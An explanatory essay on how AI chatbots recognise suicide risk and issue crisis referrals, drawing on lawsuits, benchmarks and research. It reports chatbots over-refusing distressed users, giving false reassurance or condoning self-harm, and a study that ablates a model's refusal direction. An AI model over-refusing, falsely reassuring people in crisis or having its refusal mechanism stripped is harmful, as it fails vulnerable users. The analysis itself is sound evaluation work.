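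Tang and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the referral from the effect of the refusal. A person who gets a helpline number instead of an answer may be upset about the missing answer. A banner that doesn't interrupt the conversation might not cause the same reaction. The researchers also worry that laws such as California's could encourage companies to use standard referrals that are easier to defend legally but ignore the user's circumstances.

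*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) takes a similar position, calling refusal to engage with users in crisis "a missed opportunity to help people in urgent need". Several of its authors have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot. Two work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention, and the paper recommends basing chatbots on how trained community helpers work. These interests are a reason to want evidence from outside the industry, though they don't make the argument wrong.

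In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that hotline messages appeared when the user was describing their past, not asking for help. They said the interruptions increased their distress and anger, and asked for a way to turn the messages off.

One person's anecdote can't show how common the problem is, but it illustrates why it is hard for a developer to decide whether to offer an off switch. A person who is safe and tired of false alarms would benefit from one, but a person at risk might also want one, because refusing help is common among people with suicidal thoughts. A setting that made the message smaller without removing it would be a safer compromise.

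### Raine v. OpenAI

According to OpenAI, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, received a great many referrals from ChatGPT. His parents sued the company over his death in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They said in their complaint that a trusted person might have encouraged him to get professional help, whereas ChatGPT "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place".

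The parents also argue that OpenAI could have intervened. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI was able to stop dangerous conversations, direct users to safety resources and send messages for human review. According to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the complaint says that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content, but that ChatGPT never ended the conversation, told his parents or directed him to human help.

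OpenAI gave a very different account in its answer to the lawsuit that November, saying ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company called his death a tragedy but said ChatGPT had not caused it. It also said he had told the chatbot about years of earlier risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that the referrals were to crisis resources and trusted people. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people in the weeks before he died.

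The two sides could be describing different parts of the product. The model may have written advice to seek help many times while no separate safeguard ever interrupted the conversation. But if the parents mean that ChatGPT never mentioned outside help, the accounts contradict each other. Both accounts come from the parties to the case and are not findings by a court.

If both numbers are right, the system detected danger hundreds of times and the chatbot recommended help more than 100 times, but he still died. That is strong evidence against assuming that many referrals will keep a person safe.

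The totals are not evidence of habituation, because they don't show how he responded to the first referrals or whether his response weakened later. They also don't show how many of the referrals gave a crisis line, how many suggested talking to someone he knew, or what else the chatbot wrote in the same replies. A referral may fail because the same reply contains a harmful answer. If he did reach out to people, as OpenAI says he reported, he may already have been doing some of what the chatbot advised, and the failure came after he contacted them.

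A single death also can't show what would have happened with fewer referrals or none. People who saw a referral, called and recovered have no reason to sue, so lawsuits are a poor guide to how often referrals work.

### What a needless referral costs

The usual defence of frequent referrals is that an unnecessary message does little harm, and a referral may reach someone who has told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old mentioned earlier, told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend. Only the chatbot could respond to what she had disclosed. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and at first put it down to her job search.

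Her case also shows the limit of this defence, since ChatGPT did advise her to seek help. But a system that doesn't suggest help, to avoid bothering people, would give someone in her position even less support.

In the million-user example, if each of the 19,970 people who saw a needless referral spent two seconds dismissing it, they would lose about 11 hours in total. The 960 correct referrals would lead to about six calls at the rate of the American search advertisement, which produced one call for every 163 displays. At the rate Koko's users reported after seeing a plain list of services, about 155 people would use a service. Neither rate comes from a modern chatbot, and some of those people would have found help anyway. Still, even a few additional calls would probably be worth 11 hours spread across 20,000 people.

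The balance is less favourable if the effects last longer than two seconds. If one in 100 of the people who got a needless referral became less willing to confide in the chatbot, that would be 200 people, some of whom might later be in danger. The harm would also fall mostly on people who have good reasons to write about suicide often, including survivors and the bereaved.

OpenAI has tried to reduce false alarms with a May 2026 update that, it says, uses more of the context to recognise danger "without overreacting in ordinary conversations". The update adds short notes about earlier signs of risk, and in OpenAI's tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. That is reassuring about everyday chats, but false alarms are more likely in conversations about grief or violent fiction, for which OpenAI did not publish a false positive rate.

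The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the alarm does. OpenAI says trained people review a conversation before ChatGPT notifies the user's chosen contact about possible self-harm. This check makes sense because a mistaken notification could embarrass the user or damage a relationship. Human review would be impractical for every helpline card, because the detector in the example would produce almost 19 million flags a week across 900 million users. About 95 percent of the people who saw an automatic card would not need it, so the card should be easy to dismiss and leave the chatbot's answer in place.

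## Detecting risk with more than keywords

Software can detect risk from the meaning of a message, the rest of the conversation, earlier conversations, or the person's answers to direct questions. It can also pass the case to a human reviewer. Each method can identify people at risk whom a word list misses, but the later ones intrude more on privacy or take longer.

### The meaning of one message

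A language model represents each word as a set of numbers that depends on the words around it. "I can't go on" produces different numbers in a message about a steep hike than in one about a divorce. A classifier built on those numbers can detect a new euphemism, an unlisted verb form or a passive wish to die if the message itself contains the clue, but it can't detect a factual question that is alarming only because the user mentioned losing a job ten messages earlier.

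OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time. Because the checks add little delay and the service already has the message, the main drawback is error. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its October 2025 figures that it must accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, which is the base-rate problem from the previous section. It does not report the system's sensitivity or false positive rate. Companies evidently can publish such figures, since Koko reported its classifier's sensitivity and specificity in 2019.

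### The rest of the conversation

A developer can run a classifier on more of the conversation, or train the model that writes the replies to take earlier messages into account. OpenAI took the second approach in its May 2026 update to ChatGPT, training the model to detect when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. This addresses both the veiled question and the gradual decline. Users lose little privacy, since the model already needs the conversation to write its reply.

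OpenAI reports that "safe-response performance" improved by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If this means the share of safe replies rose by half, that share was at most 67 percent before, so at least a third of the earlier replies were not safe. If it means failures fell by half, we can't work out the earlier failure rate from this figure. The test used deliberately difficult conversations, so the result doesn't describe ordinary use.

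Seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported more than 95 percent reliability on a different set of difficult long conversations. The newer test was presumably harder. Without the test conversations or absolute scores, nobody outside the company can tell how often ChatGPT still misses danger that builds up slowly.

OpenAI has also used context to decide which model should reply. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a router that would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The company argued that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. It was using the router this way by October 2025, but may have changed the system since.

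The extra reasoning takes time and may not help much. In K-Bench, the benchmark of long conversations described earlier, Vowels and colleagues compared 30 pairs of configurations that differed only in how much reasoning the model did. More reasoning raised the score for handling risk in nine pairs and lowered it in 21, with an average loss of 0.58 points out of 100. OpenAI's router changes the model as well as the amount of reasoning, so it could still help.

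A chatbot that notices danger early may still reply badly later. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 patients who put increasing pressure on three older chatbots (DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3) for up to 20 turns. A conversation ended as soon as the chatbot crossed a boundary, for instance by promising that the patient would definitely be fine or agreeing to act as a therapist.

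Breaches occurred in 87.3 percent of the conversations, on average at turn 9.2. When the simulated patient adapted to each reply instead of following a script, the rate was almost the same (88 percent), but breaches came earlier, on average at turn 4.6. False certainty accounted for about half of the breaches. Replies that condoned self-harm were much rarer.

The scripted conversations can't prove that safeguards wear down, though people often have these results in mind when they say so. If the chance of a breach stayed at about 10 percent every turn, 87 percent of conversations would still contain one, and the average breach would come at turn 7.3. The actual breaches came somewhat later, either because the chatbots weakened or because the script got harder, as it was designed to. Another limitation is that GPT-5.2 both played the patients and judged the replies, though the researchers checked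 a sample of the conversations by hand.

If a chatbot promises someone at risk that everything will be fine, it could undo the effect of a referral it gave a few messages earlier. A detector that looks for signs of danger only in the user's messages would miss that promise, so the software would have to check the chatbot's replies too.

### Earlier conversations

Someone may mention a suicide attempt on Monday and ask an innocent-looking question in a new chat on Thursday. Past attempts and self-injury are among the most reliable signs of future risk, but Saltz and Leibowicz point out that most AI systems have no access to this history.

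A separate model now writes the short notes mentioned earlier, which OpenAI calls safety summaries, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39 percent. If this is a relative increase, at most 72 percent of responses were safe before, since the improved share can't exceed 100 percent.

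Across more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI rated the notes 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because an error in a note lasts longer than an error in a reply. If a note confuses a novelist with one of their characters, for example, the mistake could affect several later conversations. The score could mean that most notes contain a small slip or that a few are badly wrong.

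The privacy risk is also greater, because the company now holds a record of someone's suicidal thoughts, written to be consulted later. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time, but its announcement doesn't specify how long or mention any way for users to read or correct them. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots lack protections equivalent to HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records.

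### Asking the person

When the context still leaves the meaning unclear, a chatbot can ask, which costs just one message.

Chatbots have been worse at asking than at noticing. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, examined VERA-MH, an automated test in which one language model plays a user, a chatbot responds, and another model grades the conversation. They generated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each up to 20 turns long, and had three clinicians rate every one. The ratings covered five things:

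- whether the chatbot detected possible risk;
- whether it asked about that risk;
- whether it guided the user to human care;
- whether it was supportive;
- whether it respected the limits of what an AI should do.

Clinicians judged that the chatbot had missed the risk in only 4 of 270 ratings. In 144, more than half, they judged that it had failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Some of the simulated users were at no risk and didn't need to be asked, so the failure rate among the rest was higher. In 41 ratings the chatbot had also failed to give a valid 24-hour crisis service.

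Newer models do better, but asking about risk still separated good models from poor ones in K-Bench. Telling a model to behave like a therapist doesn't reliably help. Vowels and colleagues found that such instructions raised one small IBM model's risk score by almost 18 points, but lowered the score in 37 of 61 comparisons and changed the average by only 0.11.

A high K-Bench score doesn't guarantee a referral either. Some conversations hit the 20-turn limit before the model got to safety planning or a referral. The scoring did not penalise the model for steps it hadn't reached, although a real user might have left by then.

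None of these studies reports how accurate people's answers are. People may deny suicidal thoughts because they fear what will happen next, and many patients who later died had denied such thoughts to their clinicians. A "no" should therefore lower the software's estimate of the risk, but not to zero.

### Human review and alerts

A trained reviewer can consider a whole conversation and recognise when it is part of a novel or a therapy exercise. Only OpenAI, which operates ChatGPT, has described such a review in detail. Its Trusted Contact feature, introduced in May 2026, lets an adult user nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept.

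If the software then detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways the user could start the conversation themselves. A small team reviews the case, and if the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a brief message with the general reason and a request to check in, but nothing from the chat. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts.

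OpenAI aims to finish each human review in under an hour, which could still be too slow for someone in immediate danger. The company has not said how often it meets the target or how many flags its reviewers reject, so the accuracy of the combined system is unknown.

The feature also works only if the user has already set it up. Chatterjee (2026) reported that the setup may be a challenge for someone in crisis, in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*. Someone who has confided in nobody may have no contact to name. Others may stop confiding in ChatGPT once they know a stranger could read the conversation.

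Alerts to parents don't require the teenager to find a setting during a crisis, but they can also fail. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of such failures. The same month, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

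Companies have avoided the further step of contacting emergency services. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that made such referrals. People with experience of suicidal crises also told them that emergency intervention can be fraught, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence.

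### What five companies disclose

The table combines these details with the systems described at the start.

| Product | How it detects risk, as far as disclosed | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Classifiers, a model trained to use context, notes on earlier conversations, human reviewers | Advice in the reply, a helpline message, a different model, an alert to a contact or parent |
| Claude | A suicide and self-harm classifier, and a model trained to suggest human support | A banner with helplines, advice in the reply |
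| Gemini | Flags prompts with a high probability of self-harm, by an unspecified method | A card for contacting a hotline, advice in the reply |
| Meta AI | "Signals developed with experts" | An alert to a teenager's parents |
| Character.AI | Detects language about suicide or self-harm "in certain cases", by an unspecified method | A pop-up with a helpline |

The description of Character.AI's system dates from December 2024, and the company may well have replaced the system since. The descriptions also don't always agree. Under the Gemini policy that Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, the model redirects a flagged user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, but when Google later announced its card, it assumed that the conversation would continue.

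None of the five descriptions includes the live detector's sensitivity or false positive rate. OpenAI has published the most, including results from a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In that test, 91 percent of GPT-5's replies met the company's own standard, up from 77 percent for the previous version.

### Can a language model grade these conversations?

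Clinicians can't read every conversation each time a company releases a model, so VERA-MH and K-Bench both use a language model as the judge. Each test's usefulness depends on whether the judge's conclusions match a clinician's.

Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The clinicians' alpha was 0.77 with one another, and the judge, GPT-4o, scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view. Both scores are respectable. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the highest rating, "best practice", and the lowest, "high potential for harm".

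The judge's misses matter more than its average. In 106 ratings, most of the clinicians found a high potential for harm, and the four language models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges missed between 15 and 23 percent of these. An automated test can therefore pass a reply that clinicians would consider dangerous. GPT-4o was too harsh about as often as it was too lenient, so its overall scores are more trustworthy than its rating of any one conversation.

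In K-Bench, the judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2 percent of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4 percent. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge was more consistent than the clinicians were with one another. This comparison favors the judge, because a consensus cancels out some individual errors. If four people give yes-or-no ratings and each is independently right 90 percent of the time, any two will agree 82 percent of the time, but any one will agree with the majority of the other three 88 percent of the time.

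In a fairer comparison, the VERA-MH study by Bentley and colleagues treated GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians. Agreement was 0.76, and GPT-4o's apparent advantage disappeared. It did about as well as a clinician, which is still good enough to be useful.

The simulated users are the weaker part of both tests. Clinicians rated how the VERA-MH users communicated as only "somewhat realistic", and their ratings of how openly a user disclosed risk matched what the designers intended 36.5 percent of the time. That is a serious limitation for studying oblique language, because a user meant to be guarded may have been quite open.

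K-Bench compared its simulated users with 50 real conversations and found substantial overlap. But those conversations came from studies that excluded people at risk, so the comparison covers only simulated users with no risk and can't show that the suicidal ones were realistic.

Both groups have commercial ties. Bentley and colleagues work for Spring Health, a mental health company, as did the clinicians who rated the conversations. Two K-Bench researchers list Kivira Health as their affiliation, and one of them has since moved to OpenAI. K-Bench's test conversations are secret so that developers can't train on them, but this makes the test harder for outsiders to check. VERA-MH's code is public.

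### Recognising risk inside the model

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether identifying a message as concerning suicide changes how models reply. The researchers gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts about suicide and self-harm. The models received each post alone, with labels describing its content, with instructions developed with clinicians, or with both labels and instructions. Another model checked the replies for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information.

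The labels made some models refuse less, but the replies were no safer. On posts from Reddit, the share of replies with at least one fault rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. On posts from X, Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave fewer inattentive replies with the labels (6.2 percent, down from 11.9), but the share with inaccurate information rose from 13.6 to 63.2 percent. The inaccuracies included irrelevant or unreliable sources of support.

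A better detector could therefore lead to more referrals, but worse ones, if the model has to come up with the services itself. A card with a number that the company has checked avoids this problem. Good instructions apparently help too. The clinicians' protocol, which instructed the model how to acknowledge the disclosure, ask about immediate safety and suggest support, significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons.

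Goel and colleagues also looked inside six models to find out why some refuse to engage with a person in distress. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for ordinary harmful requests and for harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide, and took the difference:

d = average(harmful requests) − average(harmless requests)

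The result is a direction in the space of activations, and harmful requests lie further along it than harmless ones. A post's position along this direction also predicted whether a model would refuse it when the post was about suicide. When a random post that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused was compared with a random post it engaged with, the refused post lay further along the direction 88 to 93 percent of the time.

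To test whether the direction *causes* refusals, the researchers removed it from the activations *h* while the model was working:

h′ = h − (h · d̂) d̂

Here d̂ is the same direction scaled to a length of 1, and h · d̂ measures how far the activations extend along it. Removing this direction cut Llama's refusals from 34.0 to 0.3 percent on a set of Reddit posts that included every one it had refused. Removing a random direction made little difference. But with the refusal direction removed, the share of replies with a fault rose from 48.2 to 71.9 percent, and the model mentioned the risk of suicide or self-harm less often.

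Some models seem to refuse to engage with a suicidal person partly through the same mechanism that makes them refuse a dangerous request. Switching that mechanism off gets them to respond but doesn't teach them what to say. The experiment doesn't show how a model represents suicidal thoughts, because the researchers built the direction without any examples of such thoughts. They also made these changes in only two small models, which they chose because those models refused most often. Large commercial chatbots rarely refuse in this way.

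### Recognising distress is not predicting suicide

All of these methods are meant to recognise distress a person is expressing now. Predicting who will later harm themselves is a different task, and so far nobody does it well.

Scimex's *AI tools fall short in predicting suicide, study finds* (2025) summarises a review in *PLOS Medicine* by Matthew Spittal and colleagues. The review combined 53 studies of machine-learning systems. Together, the studies used over 35 million medical records, including almost 250,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The systems classified as low risk more than half of the people who later died by suicide or returned to hospital after self-harm. Of those they classified as high risk, 6 percent died by suicide and fewer than 20 percent returned to hospital after self-harm.

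The reviewers concluded that the predictions were poor and no better than those of older questionnaires and rating scales. Most of the studies were also at high or unclear risk of bias. Many clinical guidelines already advise against using risk scores to decide who gets follow-up care, and the reviewers found no reason to change that advice.

These systems mostly used past records, whereas a chatbot can use what the person is writing now, so the review is not evidence that chatbots can't recognise a crisis. Vowels and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that K-Bench measures whether a model understands the risk a person expresses, not whether it can predict an attempt. A company that gave a helpline number only to users with a high predicted risk of suicide would be making the mistake the guidelines warn against. If someone says they want to die, that is enough reason to offer help,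 whether or not they later attempt suicide.

### How sure the software needs to be

No detector is certain, so a developer has to decide how likely a crisis must be before the software acts. Let *p* be the probability that the person is in crisis, *B* the benefit of acting if they are, and *C* the cost of acting if they are not. The expected gain from acting is:

pB − (1 − p)C

Acting is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means:

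p > C ÷ (B + C)

If *B* is 50 times *C*, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 percent. That may be reasonable for a gentle question such as "Are you having thoughts of ending your life?" Someone who isn't suicidal can say no and carry on, and someone who is may get a chance to talk about it.

A call to emergency services could save a life, so its benefit is larger, but the harm it can do increases much more. Police may arrive at the home of someone who was writing a short story, or take a frightened person to hospital against their will. The table uses invented values to show how this changes the threshold.

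| Response | Benefit (B) | Cost (C) | Better than doing nothing above | Best of the three above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle question | 50 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Alert to a trusted contact | 100 | 25 | 20% | 32% |
| Call to emergency services | 200 | 200 | 50% | 64% |

The last column is higher for the two stronger responses because the software doesn't have to choose between one of them and nothing. At a probability of 25 percent, an alert would do more good than harm on average, but a question would do better. To justify moving from response 1 to response 2, the extra benefit has to outweigh the extra cost:

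p > (C₂ − C₁) ÷ [(B₂ − B₁) + (C₂ − C₁)]

The *p* in these formulas has to be a real probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. If only 5 percent of the messages that score 0.62 come from people in crisis, the probability is 5 percent. A developer can learn this only by checking what happened in a sample of conversations with that score. The right probability also depends on the response being considered. Deciding whether to ask the person a question requires the probability that they are having suicidal thoughts, while deciding whether to make an emergency call requires the probability that they are in immediate danger, which is much less common.

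Asking the user a question also provides evidence for the next decision. In the earlier example of a million ChatGPT users, the detector flagged 20,930 people, of whom 960 showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose those 960 are the people in crisis, and 60 percent of them answer yes to a question about suicide, compared with 1 percent of the others.

| | People | In crisis | Probability of crisis |
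|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 20,930 | 960 | 4.6% |
| Then answer yes | 776 | 576 | 74% |
| Then answer no | 20,154 | 384 | 1.9% |

When a flagged user has a 4.6 percent probability of being in crisis, the chatbot is justified in asking a question but not in sending an alert. If the user says yes, an alert would be justified, and the chatbot should ask how immediate the danger is before anyone considers going further. If the user says no, the probability falls just below the threshold for asking again. But 384 people who answer no are in crisis, so the chatbot should keep a small helpline link on the screen, which bothers other users even less than a question.

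By the same reasoning, the predictions in the *PLOS Medicine* review look more useful when the response is mild. A 6 percent chance of suicide would be ample reason for a friendly phone call, though far too low to justify detaining anyone. But the systems missed more than half of the people who needed the call.

Applying the rule requires values for *B* and *C*, which nobody has measured for a chatbot's referrals. *B* depends on whether the person uses the referral and whether the service helps, so the threshold should be higher for a referral that people rarely follow. Repeating a question can also raise the threshold. If a tenth identical question does half as much good as the first and annoys people twice as much, *B* is 25 and *C* is 2, and the threshold rises from about 2 percent to 7.4 percent.
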